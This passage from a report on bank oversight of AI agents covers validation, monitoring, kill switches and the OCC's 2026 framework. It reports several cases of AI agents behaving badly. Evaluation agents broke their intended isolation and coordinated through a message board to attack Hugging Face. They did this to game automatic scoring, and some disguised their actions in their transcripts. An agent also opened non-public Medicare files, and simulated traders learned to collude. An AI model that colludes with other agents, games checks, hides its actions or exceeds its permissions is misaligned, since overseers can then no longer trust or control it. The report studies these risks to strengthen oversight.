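rᵢ = μ + βF + √(1 − β²) εᵢ

Here F is the shared signal, εᵢ is random noise specific to agent i, and μ is the average return. The correlation between the two agents' returns is β². Aldridge and Krawciw count any negative return as a drawdown. They report that the chance that both agents have a drawdown in the same period rises from 39.2% in calm markets to 79.3% under stress.

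These percentages are inputs to the simulation. Aldridge and Krawciw chose them as targets, along with each agent's chance of a loss (60% in calm periods and 85% under stress), and then solved for the values of μ and β that produce them. The resulting correlation is 0.21 in calm periods and 0.81 under stress. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each contributes to the rise.

| | Correlation of 0.21 | Correlation of 0.81 |
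|---|---|---|
| Each agent loses in 60% of periods | 39.2% | 50.4% |
| Each agent loses in 85% of periods | 73.5% | 79.3% |

Raising only the correlation takes the joint risk from 39.2% to 50.4%, while raising only each agent's own risk takes it to 73.5%. Most of the reported increase therefore comes from assuming that each agent loses more often under stress, and a firm could study whether that happens in its own results. An agent that loses money in 60% of calm periods is also an odd starting point, since few firms would keep using it. The simulation illustrates how crowding works, but it is not evidence of how large the risk is.

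Crowding has caused losses in real markets. Aldridge and Krawciw cite research on August 2007, when one or more large funds that traded shares by computer had to sell quickly. The sales moved prices, which caused losses at many other funds that had similar portfolios but no formal connection to the sellers.

Lenders face a related risk from shared fraud data. Many banks contribute to common lists of suspicious customers and devices, and an error in such a list could lead them all to refuse the same honest people. Aldridge and Krawciw expect this dependence to be stronger than the one in trading, because banks join these schemes to share signals and only a few vendors dominate the market, but they have no measurements to support this. A lender could measure how much its own decisions depend on the shared list, but not how much other banks' decisions do.

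### Programs that react to one another

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within the same afternoon, in what is now known as the Flash Crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied detailed trading records for a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index from that day and the three days before. An automated program was rapidly selling a large number of contracts. As prices fell, the most active high-frequency traders, who buy and sell within very short periods, kept to their usual trading pattern. The 2014 version of the paper concludes that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants.

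A test of one high-frequency program on its own would probably not have predicted this, since the program behaved that day much as it had on earlier days. A hypothetical example shows why such tests can miss the danger. Suppose a selling program sells one contract for every ten that changed hands in the previous minute. Fast traders buy the contracts and pass them among themselves, so that each one changes hands 12 times. Every 100 contracts the program sells then create 1,200 in volume, so it sells 120 in the next minute. After ten minutes it is selling about six times as fast as at the start.

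If each contract changed hands only eight times, the program's sales would shrink by a fifth each minute. The market's stability depends on the product of the two numbers, 0.1 × 12 or 0.1 × 8. The seller's validator knows only the first number, and the fast traders' validators know at most part of the second. Performative predictions create a similar feedback loop, but a single lender could detect that one in its own data.

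Programs that learn can also settle into harmful patterns that nobody intended. In work by Dou and colleagues (2025), summarised by Aldridge and Krawciw, simulated traders learned by trial and error to earn more than they would in a competitive market, without agreeing or communicating.

This happened in two ways. In one, the traders held back as long as prices were consistent with the others doing the same, and traded aggressively after a suspicious price movement. The threat of that response kept them all cautious. In the other, the learning process discarded strategies too quickly after bad results, which made the traders cautious. In both cases they underused their private information, which made prices less informative and trading harder for everyone else.

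Two lenders whose agents set interest rates could face the same problem. If each agent learns that cutting its rates leads the other to cut too, both may keep rates high. Each lender's validator would find an agent that is profitable and predicts defaults well. Compliance staff who searched for messages between the lenders would find none, because the lenders would have made no agreement. The evidence for learned collusion comes from simulated markets, so it shows that such collusion is possible but not that it is happening in lending.

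Aldridge and Krawciw also describe later simulations in which the outcome depended on market conditions. Learning agents either failed to coordinate, which stabilised prices, or learned to ride a price bubble together, which made prices less stable. A firm that tests its agent in one simulated market therefore can't assume that the agent will behave the same way in another.

### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

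The clearest case of interaction between AI agents comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on separate tasks and intended to isolate them from one another. Some found a way to communicate, and one set up a message board. More than 50 agents joined it within a few hours, and about 1,200 had used it by 13 July. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

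The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were impossible because of unintended faults in the evaluation. Many of them worked together to find a way to get a passing score anyway. According to METR, the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the automatic scoring worked rather than at stealing the answers. Many agents joined in although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

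The agents also divided up the work. One became a coordinator and gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with the coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the group. METR concluded that the agents together achieved things that none of them could have achieved alone.

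Testing the agents one at a time would have missed much of this behaviour. An agent that is alone has no message board to find, so a tester can't see whether it would join one. A fleet also needs only one agent to start a board, which the others can then find and join. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would start one. A validator who tests 1,000 agents separately has about a 10% chance of seeing it happen, while a company that runs 20,000 agents has an 86% chance that at least one will do it.

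Agents that follow one another's example can also multiply a small risk. Suppose an agent working alone breaks a rule 1% of the time, and this chance rises by half the share of its peers that break the rule. If s is the share of agents that end up breaking it, then s = 1% + 0.5s, which gives 2%. If the agents are more easily influenced, with a factor of 0.9, the share is 10%. A test of isolated agents would give 1% in both cases. Nagaraj and Lee analyse the general case and show that if agents defer to one another more under stress, their failures can become correlated even without a common shock.

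The graph that Narayanan and Nagaraj propose would not have predicted the spread either if it had been based on the intended design, because OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated and the graph would have shown no arrows between them. The agents' own records were not fully reliable evidence afterwards. METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

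METR's investigation had limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the transcripts. Their data left out a small part of the activity. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, but METR says it noted in the report any other removal important to the conclusions.

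The circumstances were also unusual, since OpenAI had given hacking tasks, many of them impossible, to agents with hacking skills, so the incident doesn't show that a bank's loan agents would behave like this. But a company can wrongly believe its agents are isolated, as happened here, and the lender should bear that in mind before it runs hundreds of them on shared software.

### Testing the whole system

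Bank supervisors could reply that they have already dealt with these problems, since they told banks in both the 2011 and the 2026 guidance to assess how their models depend on one another. A bank can also test its system from start to finish, which would reveal faults in the connections between models as well as in the models themselves.

For a chain of models inside one bank, this reply is mostly right. If the lender had run the new income model and the retrained default model together on old applications, it would have seen that the system no longer distinguished freelancers from salaried applicants. Wu and colleagues found the problem in their driving system the same way, by measuring how well the system detected cars and pedestrians. Running both payslip checks on the same forgeries also tests the whole system.

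The main obstacle inside a bank is the amount of work. If the lender has ten connected models and updates each of them four times a year, it has to test the whole system 40 times a year. It can run these tests on old applications without waiting for new outcomes, but those applications may not resemble next year's. The lender also has to know which models it has, and the Federal Reserve found in 2013 that some of the largest US banks did not. The 2026 guidance does not cover any agents in the system.

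The reply is much weaker for dependencies between firms. The lender can test its whole system and still not know whether its competitors use the same fraud check, or how their agents would respond to a cut in its interest rates. Its past results help only if they include a period when the shared source failed. Contracts and trade secrets prevent it from obtaining the other firms' models, which might change the following month anyway.

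The lender can still reduce its own exposure. It can ask its vendors how many other lenders they supply, and estimate its losses if a shared source failed everywhere at once. It can keep a simpler, independent model in reserve. It can also test its pricing agent against several simulated competitors, including copies of the agent, though real competitors may behave differently.

Only someone with data from several firms can measure the dependence between them. Aldridge and Krawciw propose that firms tell supervisors which outside data feeds and fraud-detection vendors their agents depend on. For fraud detection, firms would also report roughly how much weight their agents give to the shared signal. A supervisor could then discover, for example, that 30 lenders rely on the same fraud list, but not whether their pricing agents had learned to keep interest rates high. To find that out, the supervisor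 would need the lenders' pricing records for the same period and would have to check how each agent responded when another lender cut its rates.

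## Continuous oversight: what it adds to validation and where it falls short

The lender can't inspect its competitors' agents, but it can watch its own every day. **Continuous oversight** means checks and controls that operate for as long as a system is in use. It includes ongoing monitoring and adds limits on what the system may do and ways to stop it.

Suppose the lender wants to introduce the agent that handles whole applications and pays out loans without an officer's approval. The table lists six oversight steps and, for each one, the premises behind the January 2026 approval that it at least partly replaces with a check.

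| Step | Premises it addresses |
|---|---|
| Inventory of uses and permissions | A person acts on the output; the model can be judged alone |
| Parallel and limited trials | A person acts on the output; the data and outcomes keep their relation |
| Thresholds for live measures | The data and outcomes keep their relation; target and average error suffice |
| Triggers for revalidation | The model stays as tested |
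| Action logs | A person acts on the output; target and average error suffice |
| Means to stop the agent and reverse its actions | A person acts on the output |

### Limits and trials before full use

The lender's model inventory also has to list each agent's uses and permissions, because the same agent can do far more damage with access to the payment system than without it. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance the OCC issued in November, describes an inventory that links each use to its owner, provider, permissions, monitoring and backup arrangements. The OCC also suggests stating an agent's limits "in terms that can be tested".

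A bank can test whether an agent stays within its approved purpose if that purpose is worded as "May pay one applicant at most $20,000 in any 30 days, and only into an account in the applicant's name", but not if it is worded as "Helps with personal loans". The $20,000 limit would also catch an agent that splits a large request into several loans, since the limit applies to the applicant rather than to each loan. A bank may treat an action outside the approved purpose as a control failure, in the OCC's words, "even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable". This is stricter than a back-test, which counts a good outcome as a success regardless of how the system reached it.

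In a parallel trial, the agent works through real applications alongside the loan officers, but only the officers' decisions count. A four-week trial would cover about 1,600 loans. If the agent never chose a wrong account, the lender could rule out an error rate above about 0.2%. However, the agent can't send its own messages, so the trial doesn't test how it would handle replies to its mistakes.

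A limited trial fills that gap. Suppose the lender lets the agent handle a random 5% of its loans and pay out the first $2,000 of each, while an officer releases the rest of the money. Three months would give about 250 loans. If the agent made no errors, that would rule out only error rates above 1.2%, but an agent with that error rate would misdirect about three of the 250 payments, at a cost of $6,000. After each stage that went well, the lender could raise the agent's share of loans and its payment cap.

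The lender should also permanently leave a random 5% of applications with its officers. If defaults rise equally among the officers' and the agent's borrowers, the economy has probably changed, but if they rise only among the agent's borrowers, the agent is the likely cause. A back-test of the agent alone can't separate these causes. With 1,000 loans a year in the officers' group, the lender could detect a difference in default rates of about 1.3 percentage points, though only after the usual one-year wait.

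### Watching the agent at work

Next, the lender sets thresholds for the measures it monitors, such as the share of new borrowers who miss an early payment, the refusal rate in each group, and how often the agent opens an applicant's bank statements. Crossing a lower threshold starts an investigation. Crossing a higher one reduces the agent's authority, for example by sending every payment back to an officer. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's view is that monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. A single payment to a stranger's account should be enough to cross the threshold.

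A revalidation trigger is an event that requires the lender to test the agent again without waiting for the next scheduled review. Obvious triggers are a crossed threshold, a new version of the underlying language model, an edit to the agent's instructions and a new tool. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), another law firm's analysis, adds changes in the agent's authority or its access to customer data, which can alter the risk even if the model stays the same.

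The lender can adjust the amount of testing to the event. After an edit to the instructions, it might rerun 200 old applications overnight and compare the decisions. Before it lets the agent change the terms of existing loans, it should repeat the trials. A trigger works only if the lender hears about the event, so National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* lists advance notice of material changes among the terms a bank should look for in a vendor's contract.

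An action log records what the agent did in enough detail for someone to reconstruct it. In another article, National Law Review recommends keeping inputs, sources, tool use, approvals, overrides and system changes. Suppose the agent misreads a new tax form for two weeks. The lender can use the log to find the 30 borrowers who submitted the form and correct their interest rates. Without the log, it would have to review all 800 loans from that period.

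The log can also reveal unequal treatment that a comparison of predicted and actual defaults would miss, such as an agent asking one group of applicants for extra documents more often than others. The lender has to store the log where the agent cannot change it, since some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident disguised their actions.

### Stopping the agent and reversing its actions

When an agent goes wrong, the loss depends on how fast it acts and how long the lender takes to stop it. An agent without a rate limit could pay out a month's worth of loans in an hour. If the lender limits the agent to ten loans an hour, its normal volume, and staff notice a fault after three hours, the agent can pay out at most 30 loans, or $300,000, in that time.

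A circuit breaker stops the agent automatically, for example after two payments in a day to accounts whose names do not match the applicants'. A kill switch lets a person stop it. Either is useful only if somebody else can take over the work. If the lender has kept only enough officers to handle a quarter of its applications, stopping the agent leaves the other three-quarters waiting.

The easiest way to make a payment reversible is to delay it. If the lender holds every payment for 24 hours, it can cancel any that look wrong, but honest borrowers wait a day longer.

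Some corrections have legal deadlines. Aldridge and Krawciw point out that Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers, typically gives a bank ten business days to make a preliminary decision on a dispute and 45 days to make a final one. If the agent collected a repayment twice and the borrower disputed the second collection, a lender that checked its agent only once a month could miss the first deadline before it knew that the agent had caused the error.

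### The OCC's framework of November 2026

On 4 November 2026, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners assess how banks use these systems. The title is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence. Mayer Brown describes the framework as the first AI-specific one from a federal bank regulator. It is mainly for generative and agentic systems, which SR 26-2 excludes, and has sixteen components grouped under six pillars.

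| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | The consequences if it is not fit for purpose | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Cybersecurity; privacy; compliance; data governance; model risk management; human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls |
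| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Governance and accountability; human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and recovers | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

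Two components each appear under two pillars. "Human-in-the-loop" means a person approves an action before it happens, and "human-on-the-loop" means a person watches the system and can intervene. Model risk management, the whole subject of SR 26-2, is only one of the sixteen components.

The OCC accepts that validation at a single point in time may be insufficient. According to Steptoe, this is because the same input can produce different outputs, and because updates, prompts or vendors can change a system's behaviour. National Law Review adds that many systems rely on another company's general-purpose model. These reasons concern the system rather than the economy, so the OCC is mainly questioning the assumption that a model stays as it was when tested. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC still considers some principles of model risk management useful for agents, and suggests adapting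 the scope, frequency and independence of the work to each use.

To rank a use by risk, an examiner may consider seven factors, which Steptoe lists:

- the consequences of the decision;
- whether the bank can reverse it;
- the impact on customers or finances;
- the system's autonomy;
- the sensitivity of the data;
- how well the bank can explain the outputs;
- provenance, such as whether the bank built the system or bought it.

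None of these directly concerns errors that fall more heavily on some groups, though an examiner could consider that under the impact on customers.

The OCC describes four tiers. Tier 1, the most critical, covers systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or money, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). Tier 4, the lowest, covers uses that people control and that expose no customer or financial data. The lender's payment agent would probably be in Tier 1, and a spell-checker for internal memos in Tier 4. The OCC prescribes no scoring formula or fixed controls for each tier, according to National Law Review, so two examiners could place the same chat assistant in different tiers.

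### Why consequences count for more than sophistication

The OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Suppose a ten-line program pays out the lender's approved loans and picks the wrong account once in 1,000 payments. On 20,000 loans a year, it would misdirect 20 payments, or $200,000. A language model that drafts refusal letters might make a mistake in one letter out of 20, but if an officer reads each letter before sending it, she can fix most of those mistakes in a few minutes each. If the lender ranked the two systems by sophistication, it would rate the language model as the greater risk.

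Consequences are also easier for a bank to control than sophistication. The bank decides which systems its agent can use, but a vendor can make the underlying model more sophisticated overnight.

But sophistication still matters, because the ranking depends partly on the agent's permissions, and a more capable agent may find a way around them, as OpenAI's long-running model did. If the lender rates an agent as low-risk because it has no access to payments, the rating is reliable only if that restriction holds.

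The OCC's framework sets no requirements for banks. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, and tells examiners not to treat these systems as a separate category of risk. Mayer Brown observes that the OCC mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Jones Day points out that examiners may still refer to the framework in upcoming examinations. An examiner could ask the lender why its payment agent has no kill switch, but could not treat the framework as a rule the lender had broken.

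### Approaches in other jurisdictions

According to Jones Day, the OCC's framework covers national banks, federal savings associations, and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks. So if the lender had a state charter, the framework would not cover it. Other authorities check systems after approval in different ways.

| Approach | Status in December 2026 | Main addition to a one-time check |
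|---|---|---|
| US state supervisors' AI framework | Each state decides whether to use it | Questions for examiners about AI uses, vendors and agents |
| UK principles for banks' models (SS1/23) | In force since May 2024 | Ongoing validation and remedies for weak models |
| Canada's guideline on model risk (E-23) | Takes effect on 1 May 2027 | Monitoring over a model's whole life, with AI included |
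| Singapore's AI risk guidelines | Take effect in October 2027 and October 2028 | Controls that depend partly on autonomy |
| US Food and Drug Administration's change plans | In use; optional for manufacturers | Advance approval of specified changes |
| EU AI Act's post-market monitoring | Applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 | A legal duty on developers to collect performance data |

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, an association of US state regulators, released its framework on 16 September 2026. According to National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners*, it includes a guide with opening questions and a list of documents to request, a more detailed work programme, and an optional worksheet for ranking uses. Like the OCC, the association imposes no new requirements. Alabama plans to use the framework in bank examinations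 from 2027, according to National Law Review's *Alabama Banking Department Letter Previews AI Framework for 2027 Examinations*.

The UK and Canada keep AI within their general rules for models. Mondaq's *The UK's Model Risk Management Principles For Banks* lists the five principles of SS1/23: identifying models, governing them, developing them, validating them independently and mitigating their weaknesses. Under the last principle, a lender whose model predicts too few defaults might add a margin to every prediction until it fixes the model. The Prudential Regulation Authority wrote the principles to apply to any technology and planned further refinements in 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final version of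 E-23 in September 2025.

Singapore's central bank issued separate guidelines for AI on 7 October 2026. They apply to every financial institution and every form of AI, but a firm that uses AI only for tasks such as proofreading emails needs just a basic policy. Credit decisions call for stricter controls, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. Inventories and risk assessments are due in 2027, and rigorous testing and monitoring are due a year later. The central bank will consult firms again in 2027 on what further guidance they need for AI agents, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*.

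Under final guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in December 2024, the manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI can submit a "predetermined change control plan" for approval along with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan and the manufacturer follows it, those changes don't need a new application.

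The lender could agree on a similar plan with its validator. For example, it might retrain the default model every quarter with the same inputs. It could then release the new version without a full validation if that version ranks borrowers at least as well as the old one, raises no group's refusal rate by more than one percentage point, and changes fewer than 4% of decisions. The last condition keeps negative flips below 2% if the new version is at least as accurate as the old one. This saves work on changes that the lender foresaw, but it does not protect against a vendor's unannounced update or a sudden recession.

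In the EU, the developer of a high-risk AI system must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Where relevant, this includes how the system interacts with other AI systems, so the rules at least partly correct the assumption that a validator can judge a model in isolation. Developers must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. A lender that builds its own credit model counts as the developer.

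### Forty false alarms a month

Closer monitoring produces more alarms, and many of them are false. Suppose the bank has 200 models, watches 20 measures for each, and sets every threshold so that chance alone crosses it 1% of the time. If nothing is wrong, monthly checks still raise

200 × 20 × 0.01 = 40 false alarms

Suppose the checks raise 40 false alarms in a month. If each takes half a day to investigate, they occupy one analyst full-time. If ten real faults also occur that month and the checks detect eight of them, only one in six of the 48 alarms is real. An analyst who has just dismissed five alarms in a row may investigate the next one less carefully.

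Stricter rules reduce false alarms but delay detection. Suppose that of 1,670 new borrowers a month, about 50 (3%) normally miss one of their first two payments. The rate then rises to 4.5%, or about 75 borrowers.

| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms a month | Chance of detecting the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Chance alone crosses the threshold 1% of the time | 40 | 85% in the first month |
| Chance alone crosses the threshold 0.1% of the time | 4 | 67% in the first month |
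| The 1% threshold, crossed two months in a row | 0.4 | 72% by the second month |

The third rule almost eliminates false alarms if chance variations are independent from month to month. The lender can wait two months to confirm a rise in missed payments, but it can't wait that long to confirm that its agent is paying strangers. It therefore needs different rules for different measures, and the OCC's ranking by consequence is a sensible way to assign them.

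The average is still 40 when the measures depend on one another, but the alarms then come in bursts. An unusual month in one shared data feed might set off dozens of alarms at once and hide a real fault among them.

### Actions that no measure covers

Oversight can also fail to raise an alarm at all. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files in an incident involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August, one to three months later. In that time, the lender's agent would pay out about 1,700 to 5,000 loans, worth $17 million to $50 million.

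Performance measures are poorly suited to finding such an action, because an agent that opens a file it should not open may still complete its task correctly. National Law Review reports that the OCC has a similar concern about systems that take harmful actions while running normally in a technical sense. The action log is a better place to look, but the lender's agent would add about 4,000 entries a day, too many for the lender's officers to read carefully.

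Software can instead compare every entry with the agent's permissions. If the inventory lists the folders that the agent may open, the software can raise an alarm whenever the agent opens any other. This check needs no statistical threshold and produces few false alarms. Blocking access to all other folders would be better still.

Both controls depend on a well-drawn list of permissions. If the lender gives the agent access to its whole customer database because that is easier to set up, the agent can open the file of somebody who never applied for a loan, and the software will treat this as permitted. A reporting deadline that starts only when the company becomes aware of an incident, as the EU's does, would not help either. The Medicare case cannot show how often companies overlook such actions, which are hard to count because nobody notices them.

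### How many firms have these controls

Aldridge and Krawciw report that 88% of the finance professionals in a LinkedIn poll in May 2026 had no operational framework for governing agentic AI, although all of them knew that their institution or industry was using it. The poll was informal, and people chose whether to answer. Aldridge and Krawciw argue that respondents were probably more attentive to AI than most, so the true share without a framework is likely to be higher. It could also be lower, if people frustrated by the lack of a framework were keener to respond. The poll also counted people rather than firms, so it is weak evidence of how many firms have a framework.

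Aldridge and Krawciw also examined regulatory filings by 100 of the largest US money managers. Seventy-five disclosed that they used AI, and 24 of those disclosed a formal policy for governing it. This evidence is firmer than a poll of volunteers, but a firm can have a policy without mentioning it in the filing. Money managers also differ from banks, which have had guidance on model risk for many years.

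The most informative survey is by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms. The two regulators published the results in October, and the Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises them. Most of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had formal arrangements for governing AI. About 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out, but only 2%, about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. Controls on data risks before deployment were more common than monitoring and review afterwards. 81% of firms relied on vendor assurances and contracts for their most important systems from outside suppliers.

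Few of these firms plan to give agents as much authority as the lender in this example does. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that, even including planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or initiate payments. The survey describes only the firms that took part, not the whole UK industry.

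Other surveys suggest more autonomy or less adoption. CIO Dive reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. This figure probably differs from the 2% because the surveys asked different questions. An agent that is allowed to request a missing payslip without approval has some autonomy, but hardly broad autonomy. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports that Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large institutions and their affiliates and found that 30% used agents and another 25% were testing them.

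The UK results resemble the ECB's older finding that banks were often weak at checking credit models after approval. The FCA found that some firms did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that other firms had deployed AI before deciding how staff could escalate a problem. None of the reported survey results shows whether firms with better oversight lost less money or harmed fewer customers.

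### Whether to extend model risk management or replace it

People who work on bank AI disagree about where this oversight belongs. Some would extend model risk management to cover agents. At three roundtables that the Bank of England held with regulated firms in late 2025, several participants called SS1/23 pragmatic, and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI (*Summary of AI roundtables*, 2026). Banks already have the inventories, independent reviewers and monitoring routines that agents need. Under a separate regime, the lender would also have to work out which rules apply when an agent runs its loan-default model, a problem the US agencies created when they excluded agents from SR 26-2.

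Aldridge and Krawciw argue that agents need their own regime. In their view, controls built for systems with fixed rules do not work for agents that keep changing, and a written policy cannot restrain an agent whose behaviour changes after managers sign the policy. They propose four layers of control, in which a firm would review the agent's objective, monitor its behaviour in real time, test how its components work together, and disclose to supervisors what it shares with other firms.

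Several participants in the Bank of England roundtables also said that traditional validation would become unsustainable as agents spread, because validators can no longer trace how inputs lead to outputs. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits for whole systems. The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that nobody can fully validate a model whose behaviour changes after deployment. It presents the flexibility of SR 26-2 as an honest acknowledgement of this.

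A third group fears that new rules of either kind would slow useful AI. The American Bankers Association told Congress in December 2025 that existing rules cover nearly all the risks, and it warned against duplicative federal requirements and conflicting state laws (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA offers framework for AI legislation*, 2025). But two months earlier it had asked for an update to the guidance on model risk (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA makes recommendations for AI policy, regulatory reform*, 2025). The association represents banks, which pay for compliance, but its concern is reasonable. Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables also said that cautious risk departments might delay AI projects, though they disagreed about whether the caution was excessive.

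Suppose the agent would save the lender $1.2 million a year. Delaying it for a six-month review would then cost $600,000 in lost savings. The lender would lose the same amount to misdirected payments in a full year at an error rate of 0.3%, the highest rate that 1,000 error-free test runs would not rule out. If the true rate is far lower, the delay costs the lender more than the errors would have. Waiting won't reveal the true rate, but a limited trial would give the lender better evidence of it and some of the savings.

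The first two groups disagree less than they seem to, since both want inventories, live monitoring and tests of whole systems. Model risk management extends well to drift, bias and accuracy, because these concern the default model's predictions, whoever acts on them. It extends less well to an agent's actions, because a validator trained in statistics has no special skill in setting payment limits or restricting access to files, and banks already employ payments and cybersecurity staff who do. The OCC's sixteen components roughly follow this division. Aldridge and Krawciw are right that a document cannot stop an agent, but the lender can build a rate limit into its software under either regime.

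Critics of separate treatment also appeal to technology neutrality, the principle that rules should depend on the risk and not on the technology. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a discussion of this principle among experts convened by the Bank of England and the FCA. Some members stressed that long-standing principles apply to any technology, while others thought that high-risk uses might still need specific controls, such as circuit breakers. These positions are compatible if supervisors attach the control to the action. For example, a limit on automatic payments can apply equally to a language model and to the ten-line program.

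The case for new arrangements is strongest where a single bank has little control. Members of the AI Consortium pointed out that vendors often change their systems at short notice, which could cause related failures at many firms. The lender can detect a bad update in its own agent, switch the agent off and return the work to its officers, but it can't do this for its competitors. If they all rely on the same vendor, every lender may stop processing borrowers' applications on the same day.
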